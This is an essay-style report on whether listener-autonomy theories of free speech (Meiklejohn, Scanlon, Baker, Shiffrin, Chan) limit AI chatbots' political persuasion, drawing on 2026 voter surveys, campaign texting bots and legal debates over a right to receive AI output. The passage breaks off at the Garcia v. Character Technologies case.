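# Limits on AI persuasion drawn from listener autonomy in free speech theory

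## The question, and how people use chatbots in politics

Some theories of free speech rest on listener autonomy, a person's authority to decide what to believe and to weigh reasons by his or her own judgment. Their defenders argue that the best reason to stop a government from silencing a speaker is that the audience should get to hear the case and make up their own minds. The philosophers and lawyers who first developed these theories were thinking about states, pamphlets and newspapers. AI chatbots now discuss politics with a great many people, one conversation at a time, which raises the new question of whether a listener's authority over his or her own beliefs limits how an AI system may try to change them.

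Free speech theory is an odd place to look for limits on AI persuasion, because it normally protects persuasion. A government that bans a pamphlet because readers may find it convincing is engaging in textbook censorship, and the usual advice for countering a persuasive bad argument is to make a better one. So one might expect the theory to permit anything a chatbot might say to win over a voter.

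Free speech theory is still worth consulting because the protection it gives persuasion may extend only as far as the rationale for it. If persuasion deserves protection because listeners can examine a reason and reject it, then a message that works by bypassing that examination has a weaker claim to protection, and perhaps none. But this argument could easily rule out too much. Very little political speech consists of reasons laid out for inspection, and a rule requiring that would condemn most campaign speeches. It is not obvious that there is a stable position between allowing every kind of persuasion and requiring all political speech to be reasoned argument.

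In this report, persuasion means changing what somebody believes, wants or does by communicating with them. It includes fair and unfair methods, and philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. A speaker is whoever a spoken or written message comes from, and a listener is whoever receives it, including a reader. A developer is a company that trains an AI system and decides how it behaves by default, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. With chatbots it can be hard to say who the speaker is, because the words come from a model that a developer trained, and a campaign or other business may have added its own instructions.

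### Three questions

The question of what an AI system may do to change a voter's mind combines a legal question about what the state may forbid, a design question about what a developer should build, and an ethical question about what any persuader, whether a person or a machine, owes the listener.

A limit can hold for one of these and fail for another. If a man tells his sister that their late father would be ashamed of how she plans to vote, he may wrong her, but hardly anyone would want the police to investigate, partly because the officials judging the conversation would have their own interest in how she votes. A developer may have good reasons to stop its chatbot from volunteering opinions on abortion, such as the number of people the product reaches or a wish to serve customers of every party. Those reasons would not support a law imposing the same silence on newspaper columnists,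 who wrong nobody by volunteering such opinions every week. Conversely, a campaign that files its spending report a week late breaks the law without affecting any listener's judgment.

An answer to one of these questions therefore doesn't settle the others. Even if the state has no right to ban a certain kind of message, it doesn't follow that a company should build a machine to send it. Showing that the message wrongs the person who receives it also isn't enough to establish that a legislature may step in.

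### How voters used chatbots in 2026

*'Who should I vote for?'* (2026), a New York Times story from July reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, suggested that the US midterm elections of November 2026 might be the first American elections in which voters used AI in meaningful numbers. But in a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections, as Van Green reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). About half of American adults use chatbots, so most users were not using them for election information.

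Of the 8% who use chatbots for election information, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a staff report on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. These shares rest on 427 people, with a margin of error of nearly six points. The group that wanted suggestions is about 3% of all adults. Adults under 50 were more likely than older ones to use chatbots for election information, 11% against 4%.

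Other surveys with broader questions produced higher figures. In February, 13% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they used chatbots to get news. In Verasight's April poll of 1,000 adults, *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did so at least occasionally. In the same poll, 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help decide on a candidate. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) forecast that 15% of voters would seek out information from chatbots for the autumn elections, based on a poll about intentions.

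These figures probably understate how many people read AI-written political text, because they count only people who know they are using a chatbot. Google places AI summaries above its search results, and 60% of US adults say they read them, according to Pew figures cited in *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the elections non-profit States United.

Individual cases show how a request for information can turn into a request for advice. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her primary ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Claude at first gave no answer. Taylor then asked for links to progressive groups and for help with voting strategically, saying she wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor. Claude then recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. In Georgia, Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT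 which candidate was the most libertarian. ChatGPT was also reluctant at first, but it named one after Johnson told it to go by voting records. Johnson said afterwards, "I felt a bit lazy for not doing more."

It is unclear whether the chatbots persuaded these two voters of anything. Both supplied their own values and asked which candidates matched them, but Taylor was torn about the mayoral race, and a recommendation has the most influence on someone who is undecided. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion and who used a chatbot to pick school board candidates, warned in the same story that these systems tend to mirror the user's own biases and to describe candidates through them. Anthropic says it wants Claude's answers to help users "reach their own conclusions". That aim is close to listener autonomy, but Taylor's exchange suggests that it leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

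Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, cover more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on some stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

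Other testers got very different error rates. States United found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in January and February, down from 6.9% for Google and 8.2% for ChatGPT the previous autumn. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Part of the gap comes from the choice of products. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner traced three quarters of the clear errors to Claude and Copilot, and States United tested neither. The questions also differed. I would rather not guess at other causes, but a single "error rate for chatbots" would mean little.

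The omissions matter more for listener autonomy than the error rates. In tests by States United, 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete, although every person named was a real candidate. A voter can't consider a candidate she has never heard of, and an accurate but partial list wouldn't show her that anyone was missing. The omissions need not have been deliberate. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Velez also asked what the alternative was, since most voters won't spend hours in the county clerk's office.

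It is harder to say whether chatbots lean systematically towards one side. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that a team studying the answers voters get, which includes the political scientist Adam Berinsky, thinks it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias. Berinsky did say that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

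The same worry has arisen in France, which elects a president in April 2027. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, imagines voters asking a chatbot on the morning of the first round whom to choose, based on everything they have told it over the past months. Badouard also offers some reassurance, because media sociologists have repeatedly found since the 1950s that broadcasts and newspapers sway opinion less than people fear, and that friends and family sway it more. It is unclear whether this pattern holds for a chatbot that remembers months of conversation.

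### How campaigns used them

Taylor went to Claude with her own question, but other voters got a text message from a candidate's chatbot. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, is "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to restrict new data centres. But Parsi's campaign used AI chatbots to text voters because it wanted people to feel that someone was listening to them, CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Campaigns load such systems with approved material and instructions. The systems can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what each voter cares about and, in some cases, try to change the voter's mind. Early research suggests that this kind of persuasion can work.

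One supplier, Convos, sends out mass texts hoping to start conversations that win support. Its models learn only from a candidate's website, past remarks or favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). Tom Carroll, a co-founder, called the product "just as much a tool for the voter", who can text the number back at any time. Some companies also train the bot to sound like the candidate. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, described such bots learning what each voter wants from a representative and passing it on to shape the campaign's later messages. The same exchange of texts can serve as a survey, a conversation and an advertisement, and the voter may not be able to tell which she is taking part in.

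Campaigns have also begun trying to influence the answers that general-purpose chatbots give. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that strategists publish more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. Campaign websites still made up only 4.6% of the sources that the seven products cited in the data from Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, although their share relative to social media rose sharply in October.

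### A rent-control measure and six replies

Real conversations mix good information, bad information, flattery and advocacy, so a simpler example is useful. A city is about to vote on a measure capping yearly rent increases at 3%. An undecided voter who shares a rented apartment there with her elderly mother asks a chatbot what to make of the measure. Here are six replies she might get.

1. A balanced summary. The reply explains what the measure would do, gives the best arguments and evidence on each side, notes where economists disagree, and stops there.
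2. True facts from one side only. Every sentence is accurate, and every sentence counts against the measure. The reply leaves out the evidence in its favour and gives no hint that any exists.
3. An appeal to fear. The reply dwells on the landlord selling the building, the notice on the door, and the voter and her mother with nowhere to go. It offers little to show how likely any of this is.
4. An argument fitted to her profile. From earlier conversations the system has a record that she worries about her mother having to move. Out of a dozen arguments against the measure, it selects the one about older tenants, because that one is the most likely to move her.
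5. An argument from an undisclosed sponsor. A landlords' association pays for the chatbot and has instructed it to argue against the measure. The argument may be a perfectly good one. The reply does not mention the association.
6. The strongest one-sided case, on request. She has written that she already knows the arguments in favour and wants the best case against. She gets it, with nothing on the other side.

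All the replies except the balanced summary push towards a "no" vote, so that readers' opinions of rent control don't decide which replies look acceptable. A reader who favours "no" can switch them to push towards "yes" and check that the same ones still look acceptable.

The one-sided facts, the sponsor's argument and the case she asked for could all have identical wording. If these three replies treat her differently, the difference must lie in what she asked for, what she knows about the source, or the purpose for which somebody set the system up. The fear reply is different because its wording may itself be the problem. A thoughtful friend, knowing what they know, might have chosen the same argument about older tenants for her.

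## Why some theories of free speech start from the listener

Suppose the city council made it illegal for chatbots to argue against the rent-control measure because councillors feared that tenants would find the arguments convincing. The landlords' association could complain that it had lost a way of reaching voters. The voter who asked a chatbot about the measure would have an arguably stronger complaint, since the council would have decided for her which arguments she could consider. Listener-based justifications of free speech treat her complaint as the basic one because they rest on the interests of the people who receive speech, whereas speaker-based justifications rest on people's interest in expressing themselves.

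The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* illustrates the difference with a ban on Marx's *Capital*. Marx is dead, so it would be odd to think a ban today mainly wrongs him. The serious complaint belongs to living adults who might want to read the book and decide what they think of it. The voter's complaint is similar because it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot has any interest in expressing itself. For the same reason, people can ask whether they have a legal claim to hear what AI systems produce.

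### Meiklejohn's town meeting

In the late 1940s the US Attorney General barred certain classes of temporary foreign visitors from publicly discussing public policy without special permission. In *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government*, Meiklejohn (1948) pointed out that this order restricted American listeners as well as foreign speakers. The government was protecting its citizens' minds from ideas it thought too dangerous for them. He thought that citizens who wanted such protection would be admitting that they were unfit to govern themselves.

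Meiklejohn's argument starts from the premise that in a self-governing country the rulers and the ruled are the same people. They have agreed to settle public questions by voting, so their decisions can only be as wise as the voters. His model is the American town meeting, where residents discuss and vote on matters such as schools and roads. These meetings often restrict speech. The moderator decides who has the floor, stops people who wander off the subject, and can throw out anyone who keeps breaking the rules. If twenty people share a view and one of them has read out their joint statement, the others have no right to read it again.

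Meiklejohn accepts all of these restrictions, because what matters in the end is "the minds of the hearers". Voters need to hear everything worth saying, which doesn't require everybody to speak. But the moderator may never silence someone because their view seems false or dangerous. Judging which ideas are unwise is the voters' job, and they can't do it without hearing the unwise ones. For example, if a public building is open in wartime to people who say the war is justified, it must also be open to people who say it isn't.

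One difficulty is that somebody has to decide what is worth saying. Meiklejohn answers that an idea deserves a hearing if it is relevant to the question, whether or not it is sound. This prevents a moderator from excluding an idea because it seems unsound, which is the most obvious excuse for censorship, but people can disagree about relevance too. For example, a moderator who wants to protect the mayor can rule that the mayor's rental properties are irrelevant in a debate on rent control.

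Meiklejohn read the First Amendment to the US Constitution as an absolute ban on laws abridging the freedom of speech. But he thought Congress could pass laws that enlarge this freedom, for example by supporting teaching and the flow of accurate information. *Meiklejohn, Hocking, and Self-Government Theory* (2021) lists the government's duty to improve the system of expression as one of four propositions that make up his theory. Another is that the First Amendment mainly concerns the rights of listeners.

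Meiklejohn made one passing remark that bears directly on persuasion. He thought Americans were so good at engineering that they would be tempted to handle people with the same techniques, and he warned that "the manipulation of men is the destruction of self-government". But he doesn't say what separates manipulating voters from persuading them, and his town meeting has no rule against a speaker who frightens the room into a decision, unless the speech becomes abusive or otherwise defeats the purpose of the meeting.

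Meiklejohn's theory is usually criticized for covering too little. He put private expression that doesn't concern public matters under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Critics cited in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Alexander Meiklejohn* objected that this left art and much personal expression without First Amendment protection. This is a serious problem for a general theory of free speech, but it matters less here because a conversation about how to vote on rent control is the kind of speech Meiklejohn had in mind.

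### Scanlon's 1972 argument

Meiklejohn asked what voters need, while the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked what powers a free person could accept the state having over her. Scanlon's 1972 article *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* tries to explain why speech should be immune from restriction even when it causes harm that would normally justify a law.

Mill's classic argument for free speech was that free discussion helps people find the truth and understand it properly. But this depends on what happens when governments suppress speech, and in some cases suppression might spread the truth. Scanlon wanted a limit on government suppression that would hold even then. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, lay out his argument roughly as follows.

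1. A government is legitimate only if its citizens can recognise its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational agents.
2. An autonomous person has to treat herself as sovereign over her own beliefs, and over how much each reason for acting should count with her. She can listen to other people's views, but she needs reasons of her own for accepting them.
3. If she allowed the state to restrict speech in order to protect her from false beliefs, she would be allowing it to remove the grounds she needs for an independent judgement.
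4. The same goes for a power to silence people who merely advocate breaking a law. She has to judge for herself whether the law deserves to be obeyed, and those people may have the best reasons for thinking it doesn't.
5. So a state that claimed either power would be claiming an authority that autonomous citizens couldn't recognise.

The second step uses a deliberately weak notion of autonomy. Someone who obeys a law only to avoid arrest can still be autonomous in this sense, because she decides for herself whether the law is good. The state can therefore command her behaviour without having any authority over her beliefs.

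The conclusion is what Scanlon called the Millian Principle. It picks out two kinds of harm that can't count as any part of the justification for a legal restriction on expression, even if the harm would never have happened without that expression:

- (a) harm to people that consists in their coming to have false beliefs as a result of the expression;
- (b) harm from what people go on to do, where the only connection is that the expression led them to believe, or made them more inclined to believe, that these acts were worth doing.

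For clause (a), imagine a leaflet which says, falsely, that the rent-control measure would cancel every existing lease. A tenant believes it. She is worse off for having a false belief about her own home, but the city can't cite that as a reason to ban the leaflet. For clause (b), imagine a leaflet arguing that tenants should illegally withhold their rent until the measure passes. Some tenants find this convincing and stop paying, and a small landlord goes bankrupt. The city can punish the tenants for breaking the law. It can't use the bankruptcy to justify banning the leaflet, because all the leaflet did was to convince people that withholding rent was a good idea. (David Strauss later put a similar thought in one sentence, saying that government may not suppress speech because it is likely to persuade people to do something the government considers harmful.)

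The principle limits the reasons a government may give for restricting speech, but it doesn't make any type of speech immune. If someone reads the rent-strike leaflet through a loudspeaker at three in the morning, the city can stop them because of the noise. Scanlon also allowed laws against speech that gives people the means to do harm, such as instructions for making nerve gas, rather than reasons to do it. This distinction is sometimes unclear. In an example from the MIT notes, someone tells a bank robber that a particular bank has lax security, which seems both to give the robber a reason to rob that bank and to help with the robbery.

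Scanlon argues that the threat to autonomy comes from the state's reason for acting and doesn't depend on how much information is lost. This answers an obvious objection to the third step, which is that everybody makes decisions with incomplete information without losing their autonomy. A library that removes a book so that readers won't be convinced by it is claiming authority over what they believe, while one that closes at six limits their access to information without claiming that authority.

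A false shout of "fire" in a crowded theatre is a harder case. Scanlon wanted the law to be able to forbid it, but people rush for the exits because the shout convinced them that running was worthwhile, which seems to fall under clause (b). One natural reply is that people in a panic have no chance to weigh anything. If this is right, a message isn't protected just because it works by producing a belief; the listener must also have a chance to judge it. That would leave room for limits on manipulation, but it would also make the principle less clear-cut, since somebody would have to decide when an audience is no longer in a position to judge.

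### Why Scanlon gave it up

Scanlon himself came to think that his argument ruled out too much. For example, a company might falsely advertise its paint as killing mould, and some tenants who buy it might stay in damp flats longer than they would have otherwise. The case for banning the advert is that it gives buyers a false belief (clause (a)) and that they are harmed by acting on it (clause (b)). The Millian Principle excludes both reasons, so it would undermine the ordinary justification for laws against false advertising. In *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, Scanlon (2011) called such justifications "perfectly legitimate" and gave this problem as one of his reasons for abandoning the approach.

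His other complaint was about autonomy itself. In a self-described rant in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) asked, "Can we please stop talking about autonomy?" People use the word for a capacity to make good decisions, which more information can improve. They also use it for a liberty that others shouldn't interfere with, and for being responsible for one's own beliefs, which was what Scanlon had meant in 1972. These differences matter in practice. Speakers want access to a public forum, while audiences want one quiet enough to think in. If both call what they want "autonomy", the word doesn't help anybody decide between them.

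Scanlon replaced the single principle with three sets of interests in *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression*, first published in 1979. Participants have an interest in being able to express themselves and influence others. Audiences have an interest in access to information and opinion. Bystanders, who are affected by expression but are neither its speakers nor its audience, have an interest in living in a society with healthy politics and a lively culture. To assess a proposed restriction, one asks which of these interests are at stake, how much they matter for the subject concerned, and whether giving the government this power would threaten or protect them. The last question is partly empirical because the answer depends on what officials would do with the power.

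A ban on false claims about the mould-killing paint may now well serve the interests that free speech is there to protect, so the 1972 objection to it disappears. The company has little legitimate interest in lying about its product, and the ban leaves it free to say true things. Buyers badly want accurate information and can't easily test paint in a shop. Officials probably don't care much which brand wins. Scanlon makes this conclusion depend on the facts, so it could change if officials started using advertising law to protect their friends' companies.

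The false leaflet about cancelled leases, however, stays protected, even though the tenant's interest in the truth is at least as strong as the paint buyer's. People have an important interest in making up their own minds about political questions, and a government that could suppress political claims for being false would clearly threaten that interest, especially because its members have a stake in the vote. Scanlon therefore still accepts the rule that the state can't restrict speech for leading people to false beliefs, but only for discussion of how we are to govern ourselves. He rejects the claim that the rule follows from a general requirement to respect autonomy.

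For political speech, Scanlon's change of mind affects the reason for limiting the state more than it affects what the state may do. On his 1972 view, the state lacked the authority to protect citizens from false political beliefs, however honest and competent its officials were. On his later view, the reason depends largely on how people in power tend to behave.

The later view is also harder to apply, and Scanlon admits that it is a "messier business" than finding the right category. Courts and legislatures can weigh interests badly, and they are most likely to do so when they're frightened, which is when a fixed rule would be most useful. Perhaps for reasons like this, the 1972 argument still has defenders. Godfrey-Smith, in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, knowingly builds on the paper that Scanlon has mostly disowned, to defend broad tolerance of speech without claiming that tolerance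 benefits society overall. His defence concerns speech that leaves the receiver's choice intact. Coercion and threats count as interference and civil argument doesn't, but most disputes about manipulation fall in the vague area between them.

### Baker, Shiffrin and Chan

The main rival theory, which starts from the speaker, comes from the law professor C. Edwin Baker. In *Autonomy and Free Speech*, Baker (2011) argued that a state that asks people to obey its laws must treat them as able to decide for themselves, and so must respect what he calls their formal autonomy. This is a person's authority to make decisions about herself, as long as she doesn't block the same authority in others. It differs from substantive autonomy, which is her actual ability to lead a life she endorses and depends on things like money, education and health. Baker wanted governments to promote substantive autonomy,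 but only by means that respect formal autonomy.

This allows speech to do a lot of damage. In one of Baker's examples, Alice convinces Betty that Betty is worthless and should live only to serve Alice's wishes. This may ruin Betty's life, but Alice has stayed within her rights because she expressed her honest opinion and Betty always had the authority to reject it. Baker thought that protected speech typically does harm in this way, through the mind of another person who can, at least in theory, refuse the message.

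The case changes if Alice is lying. Baker denied protection to manipulative lies and genuine threats because, he argued, they don't communicate the speaker's own views and they attack the other person's authority to decide. His theory is built around the speaker, but this limit protects the listener. The limit is narrow because Baker wanted a restricted definition of manipulation. An honest fanatic who preys on Betty's insecurity would still seem to be protected.

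Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and law professor, thinks that it's a mistake to begin with either role. Speakers and listeners are both thinkers, and Shiffrin (2011), in *A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, starts from a person's interest in the free development and operation of her mind. People need speech for this because they can't see into each other's heads. They also need it to work out what they themselves think, since many thoughts are too complicated to hold in place without saying them or writing them down. Shiffrin supports this with research on prisoners in solitary confinement, who lose their grip on reality and often become psychotic. She concedes that they lack more than conversation. Her reply is that other prisoners also lose control over their lives without deteriorating to the same degree. (Baker, incidentally, told her by email that his true sympathies lay with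 a thinker-based approach.)

One interest on Shiffrin's list is in forming beliefs through processes that are, in the main and over time, free of "distortive influences". She means that what a person ends up thinking shouldn't be largely determined by outside forces other than the reasons that person is responding to. This is closer to a limit on persuasion than anything in Meiklejohn, and it covers more than lies. The reply that dwells on the notice on the door, with little evidence that any eviction is likely, might count as distortive even if every sentence in it is true. But one such reply probably wouldn't determine anyone's thinking to that extent, and Shiffrin's wording is about influence over the long run.

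Shiffrin's account of lying comes from the same concern with access to other minds. In *Speech Matters* (2014), she argues that a liar presents a statement as what she believes when she doesn't believe it. Lying is distinctively wrong because it misuses sincere assertion, the only precise way people have of telling each other what they think. If lying were acceptable, listeners would lose their reason to rely on such assertions. On this account, a lie is wrong even if it fools nobody, and deceiving someone through a clever selection of true facts is a separate wrong. The one-sided reply about rent control, in which every sentence is accurate, could therefore mislead the voter without being a lie.

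It isn't obvious how this applies to a chatbot, which may not have beliefs to misreport. The landlords' association does consist of people with beliefs, but Shiffrin thinks the speech of businesses (other than the press) can reasonably get weaker protection, because market pressure shapes it so strongly that listeners can't presume it to be anybody's sincere judgement.

Weinstein, in *Seana Shiffrin's thinker-based theory of free speech*, praised Shiffrin for avoiding the usual sharp separation of speakers' interests from listeners'. Scanlon, however, found her emphasis on self-development "unhelpfully monistic and high-minded", since people often want true beliefs for mundane reasons, such as getting the right person elected. He also suspected that she had given a theory of freedom of thought rather than of speech. He was inclined to accept a general objection to government meddling with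 people's minds, but didn't think we could use it to decide how much to protect particular kinds of speech.

Chan (2024), in *Understanding Free Speech as a Two-Way Right*, objects to ranking speakers and listeners, because communication is something people do together. Chan compares free speech to the right to marry, which lets two willing people marry each other but doesn't entitle anyone to a spouse. In the same way, on Chan's view, free speech protects people who want to communicate with each other. It doesn't let a speaker demand that an unwilling audience listen, or an audience demand that an unwilling speaker talk.

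Chan's view fits the difference between the voter who asks a chatbot about rent control and the one who gets an unsolicited text from a campaign's bot. The campaign has no claim on the second voter's attention. The view helps less once she texts back, because she is then a willing participant and the hard question is what the other side may do to change her mind. It is also unclear whether a chatbot can be the kind of partner Chan has in mind, or whether the partner is really the campaign.

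### Two readings of listener autonomy

"Listener autonomy" has so far covered two ideas. The first is a bar on interference. Nobody with power over the voter may control what she hears on the grounds that it might lead her to the wrong beliefs, and she is responsible for her own opinions, including the bad ones. The second is an interest in being able to judge well, which requires relevant information, a range of views, and enough quiet to think about them. Scanlon's 1972 argument used the first idea. Meiklejohn used both, since he would neither let the moderator exclude a dangerous view nor let twenty people read out the same statement.

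Scanlon now thinks that the interest in good conditions is one of the reasons for having free speech, and that the bar on interference is a conclusion about which legal rules best serve that interest and others. That conclusion may be correct for only some subjects.

A voter can be in a bad position to judge even if nobody interferes with her. For example, no official hid the names missing from the lists of candidates for governor that States United got from ChatGPT. A voter could have found those names elsewhere, but she would have had no reason to look. Or suppose thousands of automated accounts repeated the false claim about cancelled leases until it was hard to find anything else about the measure. Every accurate article would still be online, so a voter would have no complaint under the bar on interference.

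Interference can also improve her position. Suppose an honest and competent city office deletes only false statements about the measure. The voter ends up with more accurate beliefs and less to read. On the first reading, the office has still wronged her, because it decided for her what she was fit to hear. On the second, it seems to have helped her. A good reply, and roughly Scanlon's later argument about political speech, is that no such office exists and that a real one would soon delete true statements that embarrassed the mayor. But under this reply the two readings agree only because of a claim about how governments behave. For a company or a private persuader, one would have to make the case again from different facts.

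American broadcasting law shows what happens when the second reading prevails. For decades, the fairness doctrine required broadcasters to cover public issues and give opposing views a fair hearing. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969, in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*, reasoning that the right of viewers and listeners was "paramount" over that of the broadcasters, as Chan recounts. Four years later, the Court allowed broadcasters to refuse paid political advertisements, partly to keep the views of the wealthy from filling the airwaves. In both cases, concern for the audience helped justify limiting someone's opportunity to speak. Critics argued that the fairness doctrine instead left audiences with less to hear, because stations avoided controversial subjects so that they wouldn't have to carry replies.

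The split also matters for the replies about rent control. A developer that cared only about non-interference could let its chatbot give one-sided facts, since the voter is always free to look elsewhere. One that cared only about good conditions for judging might give her both sides, even though she had asked for a one-sided case and said she already knew the arguments in favour.

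## Whether listeners have a right to hear what AI systems say

The council that banned chatbots from arguing against the rent-control measure might reply that it had silenced nobody, because residents could still say whatever they liked and a chatbot isn't a person with a right to speak. Whether this reply works depends on whether the free speech at stake when a chatbot talks about politics is the system's, the company's or the user's.

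### The system, the company and the user

The AI system itself has the weakest claim to speech rights. Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, reviews the reasons in *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Christian List has argued that AI agents can't have moral rights of their own because they aren't conscious. John Basl and Joseph Bowen argue that moral rights require the capacity to fare well or badly, which only conscious beings have. These arguments aren't conclusive, since Eric Schwitzgebel expects theories of consciousness to disagree about AI for quite some time. American law is more settled, because the First Amendment currently protects only human beings and, through them, their organisations.

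Companies have speech rights in the United States, but it isn't clear that a chatbot's words are the company's words. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that they usually aren't. Developers build these systems to be able to express almost anything, and they can't predict how a system will answer a new question. Many answers concern subjects the developers know nothing about, or express opinions they would reject. Salib compares developers to parents, who don't speak through every sentence their child says. He thinks the words aren't the user's either, because people ask a chatbot questions to get something they hadn't thought of. He also argues that owning the system doesn't turn its output into protected speech, because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

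This argument is convincing for a general-purpose chatbot that gets a question about rent control. It is less convincing for the landlords' association, which has told its chatbot to deliver its message, or for campaigns that load a texting bot with approved talking points.

Users have interests as both speakers and listeners. They are speakers when they type a question or publish a letter that a chatbot helped them write. The council's ban affects the undecided voter as a listener.

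### The case for a right to receive

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask for delivery before they could receive "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The senders were foreign governments, whose own claim to First Amendment protection was doubtful. Justice Brennan noted in a concurring opinion that this didn't matter because the recipients were asserting their own right to receive the mail. A right to receive is a claim to hear or read what is on offer without state interference. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) applies the same reasoning to chatbots, arguing that a user can have a claim to read the output even if the machine has no claim to produce it.

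Toni Massaro and Helen Norton had reached a similar conclusion in 2016. Norton restates their argument in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* (2018). Most theories protect speech because it helps citizens govern themselves, exposes them to ideas or informs their choices. These benefits go to listeners, who can get them from a machine. Other theories rest on distrust of government, and officials who want to control what people hear are no more trustworthy when the source is a machine. Only theories that value speech as the speaker's self-expression offer an easy way to exclude AI. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 for covering chatbot output on much the same grounds, according to Dobson Santiago, although they also thought the output is often the company's own speech.

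Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, more cautiously calls it an unanswered question whether people have a First Amendment right to read something from AI. But he thinks the usual rules should apply to laws restricting AI output, because those laws affect human readers. The most important rule forbids laws that single out one viewpoint, such as a ban on chatbots opposing rent control. A ban on chatbots discussing rent control at all restricts a subject without taking sides, and courts sometimes uphold such laws. A ban on chatbots texting anybody after ten at night would face an easier test because it applies regardless of content. Libel, bribery and false commercial advertising remain unprotected when a machine produces them.

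The interests of listeners can also support regulation. Norton points out that governments may ban false commercial advertising, and may require professionals to tell their clients certain facts, because listeners need accurate information. Machines can also produce so much text that people struggle to find anything else. Norton proposes that the state may require speakers to reveal that a message came from a machine, since people use the source of a message to judge how far to believe it.

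### The case against

Salib argues that American law only weakly protects people's interest in reading what AI systems write, because listening to someone who has no speech rights is at the edge of what the First Amendment covers. On his view, a government would need only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" interest to regulate the output. The wording goes back to Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government keep a Belgian Marxist out of the country even though American academics wanted to hear him. By contrast, laws that restrict protected speech for its content normally face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law.

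Salib's main concern is catastrophic risk. He expects that laws to stop AI systems from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks will have to limit what the systems can say, and he fears that courts applying strict scrutiny would strike down the most effective of these laws. But the weaker test looks much too weak for political speech. The council could say that it wanted to spare voters confusion, which sounds legitimate. A precedent about immigration, where courts give the government unusual latitude, also probably shouldn't decide what residents may read at home.

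Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, attack the right to receive more directly. Their argument has three steps:

1. Speech requires an intention to communicate.
2. General-purpose models such as GPT-4 calculate which words are likely to come next and have no such intention, so what they produce isn't speech.
3. Where there is no speech, there are no listeners in the constitutional sense, and users have at most a weak right to the output.

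Precedent doesn't settle whether listeners have a right to hear what AI systems say. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that American courts have never required protected speech to have a human author. Atkinson and colleagues reply that no binding decision has ever protected something made without significant and intentional human involvement. They can both be right, because courts have rarely had to consider the question. *Lamont* shows that listeners can have a right to receive speech even if the sender has no rights, but the propaganda in that case was still written by people.

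Dobson Santiago answers by asking whether the text carried meaning for its reader, whatever went on inside the machine. Suppose a government banned thermometers during a heatwave so that nobody could find out how hot it was and blame officials. Thermometers don't intend anything, yet people would have much the same complaint as the readers of a banned newspaper. Scanlon's 1972 article defines an act of expression by its agent's intention to communicate, so his principle as written may not cover machine-written text. But his reason for the principle, people's authority over their own beliefs, applies to the thermometer ban too.

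Atkinson and colleagues accept that output may count as speech when a developer directs the model towards a particular message. Under the intention test, the landlords' bot would then have a better claim to protection than the general-purpose chatbot that gives the voter a balanced summary, even though the summary is probably more useful to her.

### What the court decided in Garcia

An American court had to consider some of these arguments in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intimate exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output.

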